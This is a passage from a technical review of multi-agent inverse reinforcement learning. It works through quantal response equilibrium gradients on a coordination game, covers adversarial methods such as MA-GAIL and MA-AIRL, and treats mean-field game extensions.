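| Near-perfect play between two strict opponents | Nash equilibrium | A minimax solution | Excluded, unless the observer allows a small Nash gap |
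| Signals or conventions, few records, one-step game | Maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium | A normalised exponential over joint actions | Predicted regret no greater than demonstrated regret |
| Fallible people with opposed interests | QRE | The only QRE, in the zero-sum games above | Rarer when they cost the individual more |
| Fallible people with mixed interests | QRE with a stated selection rule | One of possibly several QREs | Rarer when they cost the individual more |
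| Newcomers whose behaviour is still changing | A learning model such as DIML | Simulated learning along the record | Noise plus lack of experience |

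## One full cycle of the loop, worked by hand

Once the observer has chosen a model such as the QRE, the rewards affect the likelihood of the demonstrations only through the model's predicted policies. The reward update therefore depends on how the log-probability of the recorded actions changes with the rewards. This derivative is simple for one agent, but with several it has an extra term because changing one agent's reward also changes how the others behave.

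### The gradient for one agent

Suppose a single agent prefers better actions exponentially at every step. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe its behaviour with two functions. They set λ to 1; with λ put back in, the functions are

$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_a e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{\lambda(Q(s,a) - V(s))}.$$

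$V$ is a soft maximum, a little above the best $Q$ because it includes a bonus for randomness. For example, with λ = 1 and two actions worth 1 each, $V = 1 + \ln 2 \approx 1.69$. The QRE formula given earlier leaves this bonus out of future payoffs. The two versions are the same in a one-step game, but over many steps the algebra below requires the bonus.

The log-probability of one choice is $\lambda(Q - V)$. The derivative of a soft maximum is the average of the derivatives of its parts, weighted by the policy, so working forward through time gives

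$$\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s) = \lambda\,[F(s,a) - F(s)].$$

$F(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$, and $F(s)$ is its average over the agent's actions. For a linear reward $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, $F$ adds up features. If turning left leads to more motorway driving than the agent's average choice, raising the weight on motorways makes turning left more likely.

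Now add up the log-probabilities along the demonstrations, weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Neighbouring $V$ terms cancel, much as the added terms do in reward shaping, and what remains is

$$L(\theta) = \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]\Big), \qquad \nabla L = \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi\Big]\Big).$$

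The gradient is the demonstrators' average features minus the model's, as in Ziebart's method. The cancellation assumes that the recorded next states follow the transition rule on average, which is only roughly true of a small data set. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) use the same cancellation in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* and trace the loop to econometrics, where it is called the nested fixed point algorithm.

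The two derivations differ when transitions are random. Multiplying Ziebart's path formula by the transition probabilities extends it to that case, but Gleave and Toyer show that the result favours risky shortcuts. It gives a high-reward path a high probability even if the agent needs luck to complete it, as though the agent could control the random transitions.

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) proved in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that $L$ is concave for linear rewards. Any point where the gradient is zero is then a global maximum, so a one-agent loop cannot get stuck at a poor fit.

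### What the other agents add

With several agents, one option is to fix the other agents' policies at the model's current predictions. Agent $i$ then faces a single-agent problem, and the formula for $\nabla \ln \pi_i$ applies with the features averaged over the others' actions. The result is the *frozen-opponent gradient*.

In games with many steps, the observer has to compute $F_i(s,a_i) - F_i(s)$ for each recorded choice, because this gradient no longer reduces to demonstrated features minus predicted features. The other agents in the recordings behaved differently from the current model's predictions, so the recorded next states do not follow the induced transitions and the $V$ terms do not cancel.

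The frozen gradient is also incomplete. If agent $i$'s reward changes, its policy changes, the others respond to that, and $i$ responds to them. Write $f_i(\pi_{-i}, \theta_i)$ for agent $i$'s soft response to the others, so that an equilibrium satisfies $\pi = f(\pi, \theta)$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \pi}.$$

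The frozen gradient replaces the inverse with the identity $I$. When the agents' repeated responses to each other die out, the inverse equals $I + J + J^2 + \dots$, where each term after $I$ adds one more round of responses.

### Working through a coordination game

Two players each choose A or B. Both get θ if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The observer knows everything except θ. If the opponent plays A with probability $p$, then A is worth $\theta p$ and B is worth $1 - p$, so in a QRE

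$$p = \sigma\big(\lambda((\theta + 1)p - 1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

In this example, λ = 1 and the demonstrators choose independently, each playing A 70% of the time. The loop starts at θ = 0.

The forward step solves $p = \sigma(p - 1)$. Starting from $p = 0.5$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives 0.378, 0.349, 0.343 and then 0.341, where it settles. When matching on A earns nothing, the predicted players choose A about a third of the time.

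For the reward update, the log-likelihood per observed choice is $0.7 \ln p + 0.3 \ln(1 - p)$. With the opponent frozen, its derivative with respect to θ is

$$g_{\text{frozen}} = \lambda\, p\,(0.7 - p) = 0.341 \times 0.359 \approx 0.122.$$

The factor $p$ is there because θ only pays when the opponent also plays A. The full gradient divides this by one minus the strength of the players' responses to each other:

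$$g_{\text{full}} = \frac{g_{\text{frozen}}}{1 - \lambda(\theta + 1)\,p(1 - p)} = \frac{0.122}{1 - 0.225} \approx 0.158.$$

The 0.225 means that when one player raises its probability of A by one percentage point, the other raises its own by about a quarter of a point. With a step size of 2, the new θ is 2 × 0.158 = 0.316, and the cycle begins again:

| Cycle | θ | Predicted p | Frozen gradient | Full gradient |
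|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.341 | 0.122 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.376 | 0.122 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.430 | 0.116 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 1.061 | 0.516 | 0.095 | 0.196 |
| 5 | 1.453 | 0.637 | 0.040 | 0.093 |
| 6 | 1.638 | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

As θ increases, the full gradient first rises, from 0.158 to 0.196. A concave function's gradient can't rise, so the one-agent guarantee of concavity does not hold in this two-player game, even though the reward is linear in θ. The likelihood still has a single peak because $p$ keeps rising with θ.

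We can check the answer without the loop. At $p = 0.7$ the QRE equation becomes

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.7\,\theta - 0.3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{0.847 + 0.3}{0.7} \approx 1.639.$$

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) estimates unknown payoffs in this way, by putting observed frequencies into the QRE equation. The method needs a value of λ from another source. The paper reports that 1.05 fitted one set of laboratory games best, and using 1.05 instead of 1 here would lower θ to 1.58. With 100 independent choices instead of unlimited data, sampling error would give θ a standard error of about 0.14.

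*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) gives the general version of this shortcut, a linear system that relates reward weights to log ratios of action probabilities. Solving the system requires a usable estimate of every action's probability, and its least-squares error bound gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer. The loop doesn't need a separate frequency for every action in every state, so it can pool evidence across states through a shared reward function.

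### When the frozen update gives the same answer

In the coordination game, both gradients contain the factor $0.7 - p$, so they are zero at the same θ. They have the same sign as long as the denominator is positive. At λ = 1 the denominator is positive for every θ between 0 and 3, but at λ = 3 it can reach zero.

With a step size of 2, the frozen update takes 16 steps to get as close to the answer as the full update does in five. The difference is largely due to the step size, since with a step size of 4 the frozen update reaches 1.635 after five steps. With only one parameter, leaving out the opponent's response changes the size of each update but not its direction.

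More generally, if some reward makes the model reproduce every action frequency in the demonstrations, both gradients are zero at that reward. The gradients can disagree when no reward fits exactly, which is usual with real data.

To see this, change the game so that only player 1's θ is unknown, and player 2 is known to get 1 for matching on either action. Both still choose A 70% of the time in the recordings. If player 1 plays A 70% of the time, though, the model predicts only 60% for player 2, so no θ fits both players. The two updates now stop in different places:

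| Update | θ | Player 1 chooses A | Player 2 chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen opponent | 2.09 | 70% | 60% |
| Full gradient | 2.27 | 73% | 61% |

The frozen update ignores player 2's recorded choices, because player 2's payoffs do not contain θ. The full gradient uses them as indirect evidence: player 2 chooses A more often than expected, which suggests that player 1 does too. It therefore accepts a slightly worse fit to player 1 in return for a better fit overall. (Fixing player 2 at the recorded 70%, instead of at the model's current prediction, would give 1.64 again.)

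Even when the model is right, ignoring this evidence makes the estimate less precise. In the modified game with a true θ of 2.09, the frozen estimate has about 20% more variance in large samples, so it needs about 20% more recorded encounters to be equally precise. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, describes the same trade-off for an estimator called nested pseudo-likelihood. This estimator looks for the rewards that fit best when everyone's choice probabilities are held fixed, and requires those probabilities to be an equilibrium under the rewards. With unlimited data it finds the right answer, but in games it has a larger variance than full maximum likelihood. With one agent, the two are equally precise in large samples.

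### What the full gradient costs

That loss of precision has to be weighed against the computation that $J$ requires. $J$ has a row and a column for every action probability of every agent in every state, so in models of competing firms it can have billions or trillions of entries. According to the 2021 survey, no empirical study of dynamic games with multiple equilibria had computed the full maximum likelihood estimate. The full likelihood is also not always the safer choice, because standard Newton steps on it often diverge when data are limited, according to *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (2019).

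For two-player zero-sum games, the exact gradient is much more practical. In *What Game Are We Playing?*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) find the QRE with Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear system built from the payoffs and the current policies. They then differentiate the equilibrium conditions, which gives a linear system with the same matrix. Solving this system once gives the derivative of the likelihood with respect to every payoff in the table. The same approach works for games played over several moves if the computation follows the game tree. In one-card poker, this avoids a payoff table in which each player would have $2^{26}$ complete strategies.

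In *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zheng, King and Lu (2026) explain that single-agent methods for avoiding second derivatives do not carry over directly, because their formulas rely on properties of a single policy and here two policies depend on each other. They instead add a penalty for the combined amount the two players could gain by deviating. This penalty needs only first derivatives, which can be estimated from sampled play. The method is meant for any objective that depends on the equilibrium of a regularised zero-sum game, which could include a likelihood.

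### Feature matching is a different update

Many algorithms apply the one-agent rule unchanged to games. In *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021) solve for a noisy equilibrium, estimate each agent's average features under it by simulation, and adjust the agent's weights according to how those averages differ from the demonstrated ones. In the first cycle of the coordination game, the compared feature is how often both players choose A, which is 49% in the demonstrations and 11.6% in the model. The difference of 0.374 doesn't match either gradient above, because the demonstrated average includes the opponent's recorded behaviour as well as the player's own.

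This rule also stops at θ = 1.64 in the original game. In the modified game it stops at 2.52, so each of the three updates gives a different value of θ there. Feature matching has a solution at the right reward when the model can reproduce the demonstrations exactly. Otherwise, matching average features and maximising likelihood are different goals.

The feature difference is the exact gradient if the two agents choose jointly. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives it that way, using the team model from the previous section instead of a QRE and summing the two agents' rewards. Applied to the original coordination data, the team model gives θ = 1.10 and fits badly. It predicts that the players will mismatch in 11% of encounters, but they mismatch in 42%.

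A third simplification treats each agent's choice as a response to what the others actually did. Yu and colleagues proved that maximising these separate likelihoods approaches the maximum of the joint likelihood as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators follow their stochastic best response model. The coordination data come from a QRE, and on them the method would give θ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, since players choose A 70% of the time when their opponent chooses A. An observer who uses a simpler gradient can therefore adopt a different model of behaviour without noticing.

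### The general procedure

The pseudocode below covers both the frozen and the full update. It computes the full gradient by first solving a linear system for a vector $v$, so it needs only one linear solve per cycle, regardless of the number of reward parameters. The label [data] marks averages over the demonstrations, and [sim] marks quantities that the observer can compute exactly in a small game with known transitions but must otherwise estimate from simulated play.

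```
input: demonstrations D, rationality λ, step size α, initial θ

repeat
    # Forward problem
    π ← a solution of π_i = f_i(π_{-i}, θ_i) for every agent i   [sim]

    # Effect of each action probability on the fit
    ℓ ← derivative of the average log π_i(a_i | s) over D
        with respect to π                                       [data]

    # Choose one
    frozen opponents:  v ← ℓ
    full gradient:     v ← solution of (I − J)ᵀ v = ℓ,
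                       where J = ∂f/∂π                           [sim]

    # Reward update
    for each agent i:
        g_i ← (∂f_i/∂θ_i)ᵀ v_i                                  [sim]
        θ_i ← θ_i + α g_i      (if agents share θ, add up the g_i)
until θ and π stop changing

return θ, π
```

The derivative $\partial f_i/\partial\theta_i$ contains the feature totals $F_i$. To estimate them, the observer can simulate from a recorded state, once with the recorded action and once with an action drawn from the policy, and compare the features that follow. A few simulations per update may be enough. In the one-agent case, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues use one demonstrated trajectory and one simulated trajectory per update.

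Errors in $J$ do more damage because solving the linear system magnifies them. At the solution of the coordination game, the response strength is 0.55, so the full gradient is 2.2 times the frozen gradient. Estimating the response strength as 0.65 would raise that factor to 2.9, and estimating it above 1 would reverse the full gradient's sign.

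## Training reward and policy networks together in large games

The procedure so far computes an exact equilibrium for every guess at the rewards, and the exact derivative of the likelihood at that equilibrium. Neither computation is available when robots move through continuous space, or when nobody can write down the transition rule and the observer has only a simulator. Methods for such games approximate both. They represent the policies and rewards with neural networks, use reinforcement learning to improve the policies a little in every cycle, and replace the likelihood with a classifier that compares simulated with demonstrated behaviour.

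### One classifier per agent

MA-GAIL, the method of *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extends GAIL, a single-agent imitation method that Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Each agent $i$ has a policy network $\pi_i$ and a classifier $D_i(s, a_i)$, called a *discriminator*. The classifier estimates the probability that a state and action come from the demonstrations rather than from the current policies. Training works towards

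$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\; \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\ln D_i(s,a_i)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D_i(s,a_i))]\Big).$$

The classifiers learn to distinguish demonstrated steps from those the policies generate. Reinforcement learning then trains the policies with $\ln D_i$ as agent $i$'s reward, so a policy gets a higher reward for steps that its classifier wrongly classifies as demonstrated. After that, the classifiers train again on the new behaviour.

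If a state–action pair has frequency $\rho_E$ in the demonstrations and $\rho_\pi$ under the current policies, a fully trained classifier outputs $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$. Suppose a driver waits in 90% of recorded encounters and the current policy waits in 50%. The output is 0.9/1.4 ≈ 0.64 for waiting and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 for going. With the natural log of the output as the reward, waiting earns 1.35 more than going, so the policy shifts towards waiting. Once the policy also waits 90% of the time, both outputs are 0.5 and both actions earn the same. The classifier then no longer reflects the driver's preference for waiting, because its output measures only how far the policy is from the data.

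The approach is related to feature matching. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, adversarial estimation with a logistic classifier approaches optimally weighted matching of simulated and observed averages when there is enough data. The classifier determines which averages to compare, so researchers don't have to specify the features by hand.

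MA-GAIL's derivation starts from the Nash equilibrium. Song and colleagues show that inferring rewards and then solving the game amounts to matching each agent's state–action frequencies to the demonstrated ones while the other agents follow the experts' policies. The proof assumes that the game has a single solution under the inferred rewards. It also requires the experts' policies, which the observer doesn't have, so the practical algorithm runs all the learned policies together.

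Each classifier receives its own agent's action but not the other agents' actions, so it can miss a lack of coordination when the demonstrators coordinate through something missing from the state. In the earlier one-step example with an unrecorded traffic light, neither classifier could distinguish the demonstrators from two drivers who choose by independent coin flips, even though those drivers sometimes crash. Over several steps, the classifiers can detect the difference because a crash affects the later states.

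The observer can also use what is known about the rewards to decide which agents share a classifier. Teammates can share one, strict opponents can share one whose output counts for one side and against the other, and otherwise each agent has its own. This choice affected results in keep-away, where one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to stop it. Against an adversary trained by behaviour cloning, which learns to predict recorded actions from states, the agent scored 28.7 with separate classifiers, 26.6 with a shared one and 24.2 when it was also trained by behaviour cloning. In a cooperative task where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, the shared classifier gave expert-level performance with 200 demonstrations, while behaviour cloning remained far below that level with 400.

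MA-GAIL can also adapt to a changed environment if it is trained there. Song and colleagues recorded bipedal walkers carrying a plank over smooth ground, then trained imitators on bumpy ground with lighter weights. With ten demonstrations, the walkers trained with MA-GAIL failed in 26% of attempts, compared with 40% for those trained with behavior cloning.

### Noisy best responses in turn

Yu and colleagues designed MA-AIRL to recover the agents' rewards, which MA-GAIL does not do. It is based on the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). In a one-step game, the process that defines this equilibrium can start from any joint action. Agent 1 picks a new action with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r_1(a_1, a_{-1}))$, given the others' current actions. Agent 2 then responds to the updated actions in the same way, and the agents keep taking turns. The LSBRE is the long-run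 distribution of their joint actions.

In the junction with λ = 1, a driver facing a waiting car goes 88% of the time, and a driver facing a moving car almost never does. In the long run, exactly one driver goes in 94% of encounters, both wait in 6%, and they crash in fewer than one in 5,000. The symmetric QRE gave far more crashes and stand-offs because its drivers choose without knowing each other's moves, while LSBRE drivers choose as if each could see the other's actual move first.

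For games with several steps, the construction begins at the last step and works backwards. The immediate reward gives way to a total that includes the future:

$$Q_i^t(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_i^{t+1}(\cdot \mid s')) + Q_i^{t+1}(s',a')\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy bonus from the previous section. At every step, the agents take turns responding to one another with these totals as payoffs.

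Yu and colleagues assume that the demonstrators follow a unique LSBRE. This is a mild assumption for a finite game with a fixed order of turns, because the process has only one long-run pattern, but that pattern can depend on the order. In matching pennies, A wins 1 from B if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. With λ = 1, the coins differ 88% of the time if B responds last in each round, and match 88% of the time if A does. Real players who choose simultaneously have no last mover to settle which pattern applies. The problem doesn't arise when the agents share a reward, since all their responses fit a single joint distribution. Yu and colleagues argue that in other games the inconsistency becomes small when the response probabilities come from a large data set.

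### Getting a reward out of a classifier

The joint distribution in an LSBRE usually has no formula, so its likelihood is out of reach. MA-AIRL maximises a *pseudolikelihood* instead, the product of each agent's probability of its recorded action given what the others did. In a one-step game, each factor needs only a sum over that agent's own actions, not over all the joint actions. The gradient for agent $i$ is

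$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\nabla r_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid a_{-i})\,\nabla r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\Big],$$

which is Ziebart's comparison of demonstrated and expected features, with the other agents held at their recorded actions.

Over many steps, even one agent has too many possible trajectories to sum over. MA-AIRL estimates the sum by *importance sampling*: it draws trajectories from a policy network $q_i$ and gives extra weight to those that $q_i$ produces too rarely. The estimate is most reliable when $q_i$ is close to the policy that the current reward implies. Training $q_i$ on that reward therefore both improves the sampler and approximately solves the forward problem.

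The reward function and the policy meet in a classifier of a particular form:

$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i) + q_i(a_i \mid s)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln D_i - \ln(1 - D_i) = f_i - \ln q_i(a_i \mid s).$$

The policy uses the right-hand quantity as its training reward. The average of $-\ln q_i$ is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises $f_i$ plus entropy, as the demonstrators do in the model when λ = 1.

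The output still flattens to 0.5 when imitation succeeds, but now this happens when $f_i = \ln q_i$, and $q_i$ by then equals the demonstrators' policy. In the example of the driver who waits 90% of the time, $f$ for waiting exceeds $f$ for going by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. With a fully trained classifier it does so from the beginning:

| Policy waits | MA-GAIL: signal for waiting minus going | MA-AIRL: $f$ for waiting minus going |
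|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 0 | 2.20 |

In a one-step game, 2.20 is the difference in reward that an exponential choice rule with λ = 1 would need to produce this behaviour. In a longer game, $f_i$ is closer to an *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's typical prospects in that state, with all later rewards included. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that an advantage contains no information beyond the expert's choice probabilities. The hard part is to separate the immediate reward from the rest, which MA-AIRL attempts by building $f_i$ from two networks:

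$$f_i(s,a,s') = g_i(s,a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

The $h_i$ terms have the form of reward shaping. The hope is that they absorb the value of future states and leave the reward in $g_i$. (Shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, so the behaviour alone cannot force this division.)

For one agent, the lecture note gives sufficient conditions. The true reward and $g$ depend only on the state, transitions are deterministic, training reaches an exact optimum, and the data cover enough connected transitions. Then

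$$g(s) = r(s) + C, \qquad h(s) = V(s) + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

for some constant $C$. Several agents undermine the condition on transitions even in a deterministic simulator, because the others' random choices make the next state random from agent $i$'s point of view. The conditions also exclude the reward that MA-AIRL's published algorithm uses, which depends on the agent's own action as well as the state.

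### The training loop

Put together, a training run looks like this:

```
input: demonstrations D, a simulator of the game

train each policy q_i by behaviour cloning
repeat
    run all the policies together in the simulator

    for each agent i:                        # reward update
        adjust g_i and h_i so that D_i better separates
        demonstrated steps from simulated ones

    for each agent i:                        # part of the forward problem
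        improve q_i by reinforcement learning,
        with g_i or f_i − ln q_i as its reward
until the policies and rewards stop changing

return policies q, rewards g
```

Neither the policy step nor the reward step runs to completion. The classifiers are trained against policies that keep changing, and each policy learns alongside partners that are also learning. The observer needs a simulator but can treat it as a black box.

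Even under the right reward, reinforcement learning can settle into an equilibrium that the demonstrators did not play, and the classifiers would then change a reward that was already right. Yu and colleagues start from behaviour cloning to reduce the exploration needed. This probably also helps the policies reach the demonstrators' equilibrium, since they begin close to what the demonstrators did.

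The implementation's one departure from the theory is that each network $q_i$ receives only the state, whereas an agent's choice in an LSBRE also depends on what the others are doing at that moment. Two such networks could not reproduce the junction's LSBRE, in which exactly one driver goes 94% of the time and each is equally likely to be that driver. If the drivers chose independently and had the same probability of going, exactly one would go in at most half of all encounters.

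### What the MA-AIRL experiments measured

Yu and colleagues first trained expert policies on known rewards by reinforcement learning, then hid the rewards and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps. The experts were not computed as an LSBRE, so the tests show how the method does when its model of behaviour holds only approximately. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks:

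| Policies | Average return |
|---|---|
| Experts | −43.2 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 |
| Random | −391.3 |

MA-AIRL falls short of the experts by about half as much as MA-GAIL, though both gaps are small compared with the gap between random play and the experts. In cooperative communication the two methods are practically tied, with MA-AIRL at −12.73, MA-GAIL at −12.81 and the experts at −12.71.

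The keep-away result is more ambiguous. An expert agent scored −6.80 against the expert adversary and −7.37 against the adversary trained with MA-AIRL. Yu and colleagues count this in MA-AIRL's favour because the adversary is supposed to lower the agent's reward, but the difference also means that the trained adversary departs from the expert it was meant to imitate.

MA-AIRL's clearer advantage is in the rewards it learns. In keep-away, the average Pearson correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.694 for MA-AIRL and 0.445 for MA-GAIL. In cooperative navigation, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and fell sharply during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. We would expect this pattern from the flattening in the driver example.

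A correlation of 0.694 leaves about half of the variance in the true reward unexplained, and even a much higher correlation would not guarantee good decisions. Suppose waiting earns 11 and going earns 10 at one junction, while waiting earns 1 and going earns 0 at another. A learned reward that swaps the two values at each junction has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward but favours the wrong action at both. The correlation is high because rewards differ much more between junctions than between actions, but a driver can only choose between actions. Reward shaping can also lower the correlation without changing any decision. Correlation also ignores the reward's scale, which affects how a noisy agent behaves.

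A more demanding test is to change the environment and train new policies on the learned reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes such a test from the original single-agent AIRL work, in which a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. The policy from GAIL failed completely, while an agent trained on AIRL's reward learned a new crawling gait. The experiments on MA-AIRL tested only imitation and correlation, so they don't establish that its rewards transfer to a changed environment with several agents.

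### Continuous control when the dynamics are known

Engineers often know the equations of motion for robots and cars, so they can solve the forward problem without reinforcement learning. Mehr and colleagues compute a noisy equilibrium called the entropic cost equilibrium, which is a QRE for continuous actions, with costs instead of rewards and λ = 1. They proved that, like the one-step QRE, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game with an entropy bonus added.

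If the next state is linear in the current state and actions, with Gaussian noise, and the costs are quadratic, the equilibrium policies have a closed form. Each agent draws its action from a normal distribution. Leaving out the time index and putting λ back in,

$$a_i \sim \mathcal N\big(-P_i s - \alpha_i,\; \Sigma_i\big), \qquad \Sigma_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(R_{ii} + B_i^\top Z_i B_i\big)^{-1}.$$

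$R_{ii}$ is the cost of the agent's own effort, $B_i$ describes how its action moves the state, and $Z_i$ describes how steeply its future costs rise as it moves away from its preferred state. The mean is the action a perfectly rational player would take. The noise is smallest in the directions where errors add the most cost, so a driver with a high penalty for drifting sideways steers more precisely than they control their speed. A backward pass through time finds the solution, solving one system of linear equations at each step for all the agents' $P_i$ together.

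Real vehicles have nonlinear dynamics, so the solver starts with a trial trajectory and approximates the game around it as a linear-quadratic game. It solves that game, moves part of the way to the new trajectory, and repeats the process until the trajectory stops changing. As with Khakpour and colleagues' solver, the starting point influences which equilibrium it finds.

Mehr and colleagues fit the cost weights by the feature matching described earlier and compared the result with a method that fits each agent separately, treating the others as moving obstacles. In one simulated two-agent collision avoidance task with new starting positions, the divergence between predicted and demonstrated closeness to the other agent was 0.044 for their method and 1.766 for the separate fits. Their method had an advantage because the demonstrations came from the same equilibrium solver it uses. In one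 of the three-agent tasks, the separate fits better reproduced every agent's control effort.

The evidence from human drivers comes from 87 merges at one motorway on-ramp in China. The game model predicted positions better than the separate fits and about as well as the intelligent driver model, an expert-designed formula that Mehr and colleagues tuned to the same data. It predicted an average speed of 3.37 m/s for the merging cars, close to the true 3.27 m/s. However, it was the least accurate of the three on the gap between the merging car and the one behind it, predicting 8.7 m against a true 7.4 m. Unlike MA-AIRL, the method requires known dynamics and hand-picked features.

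### Populations instead of individuals

With thousands of agents, training a network for each is impractical. If the agents are interchangeable and each has little effect on the others, a *mean-field game* can represent them by a distribution $\mu$, the share of agents in each state. A driver then responds to how full the roads are, not to particular cars. For 100 drivers on ten road segments, the joint state has $10^{100}$ possible values, while $\mu$ has ten entries.

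A mean-field equilibrium is a pair $(\pi, \mu)$ in which $\pi$ is a best response to $\mu$ and a population following $\pi$ produces $\mu$. Solving the forward problem is again a loop of finding the best policy for the current $\mu$, computing the $\mu$ that this policy produces, and repeating.

An early inverse method from 2018 treated the population as one decision-maker with an average reward. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2022) showed that this is valid only if the equilibrium maximises the population's average reward. Selfish drivers, for example, crowd onto the fastest road until it is no longer fast, which does not maximise the average reward, so the 2018 method would infer the wrong reward for them. The 2022 paper infers an individual's reward instead, but assumes that nobody makes mistakes.

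Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, allow for mistakes by adding an entropy bonus, whose coefficient β is a temperature equal to 1/λ. The equilibrium is then unique if λ is small enough for the scale of the rewards, and for their method, MF-AIRL, they assume that the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium. A change in the reward should change the crowd's distribution $\mu$, which makes the likelihood intractable, so their main simplification is to replace $\mu$ with $\hat\mu$, the distribution observed in the demonstrations. If 70% of the recorded drivers are on the motorway, the model holds congestion at that level whatever the current guess at the rewards. This leaves a single-agent problem, to which they apply the AIRL classifier with $\hat\mu$ as an extra input.

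This shortcut resembles fixing player 2 at the recorded 70% in the earlier coordination game. Chen and colleagues proved that it leads to the right answer as demonstrations accumulate, provided the model is correct. With little data, errors in $\hat\mu$ cause errors in the fitted reward.

They tested MF-AIRL on five simulated games, including malware spreading through a network and firms investing in product quality. After changing the transition rules, they computed a policy from each learned reward and compared it with the experts' new policy. MF-AIRL had the smallest deviation in all five games. In the investment game, its deviation was 0.24, against 0.78 for the 2022 method and 1.06 for the 2018 one. But in a game of choosing left or right, MF-AIRL's policy earned −1.70 when the experts earned −0.64. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because each method received the true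 new population distribution and only had to find an individual's response to it. Predicting a new toll's effect on traffic, for example, would also require predicting the new distribution of drivers.

Modelling mistakes helps only if the demonstrators make some. When Chen and colleagues used perfectly rational demonstrators, the 2022 method did slightly better on average than MF-AIRL. MF-AIRL did better even at λ = 10, where mistakes are rare.

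*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) adds context variables to the MF-AIRL classifier to handle demonstrations from several related tasks. Another group replaced the classifier with optimisation problems that have convergence guarantees. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) uses flexible, non-linear rewards in games with discounting. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) covers agents who care about their long-run average reward.

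Alkır and colleagues look for the highest-entropy policy that matches the demonstrated features and keeps the demonstrated population distribution stable. With that distribution fixed and linear rewards, the problem is convex, and gradient descent with a constant step size provably converges. Non-linear rewards are harder without discounting, because the usual iterative calculation of values may not converge. They therefore assume that every action in every state has at least a small probability of leading to some common distribution of next states. Subtracting this common part from the transitions has much the same effect as a discount factor. In two simulated examples, the recovered policies closely matched the experts'. The guarantees treat the experts' population distribution as known, so they apply to explaining the observed population. Predicting a different one would still require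 solving the game.

### Successors and comparisons since 2025

MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL now serve mostly as baselines and as frameworks that other researchers extend. One extension, *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025), addresses the need for many demonstrations by rotating and reflecting the recordings along with the robots' actions. Four rotations and four reflections turn one demonstration into eight. The method also trains the classifiers to recognise transformed behaviour. The policies needed fewer demonstrations in simulated tasks, and the method worked on physical robots.

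Tian and colleagues also proved that the extra data cannot worsen a worst-case bound on the reward error. The proof treats the agents as a team whose joint policy is optimal for one shared reward, so it doesn't cover competing agents. It also assumes that the demonstrators behave symmetrically, which is plausible for robots in an open arena but not for road traffic, because mirroring the data would put cars on the wrong side of the road.

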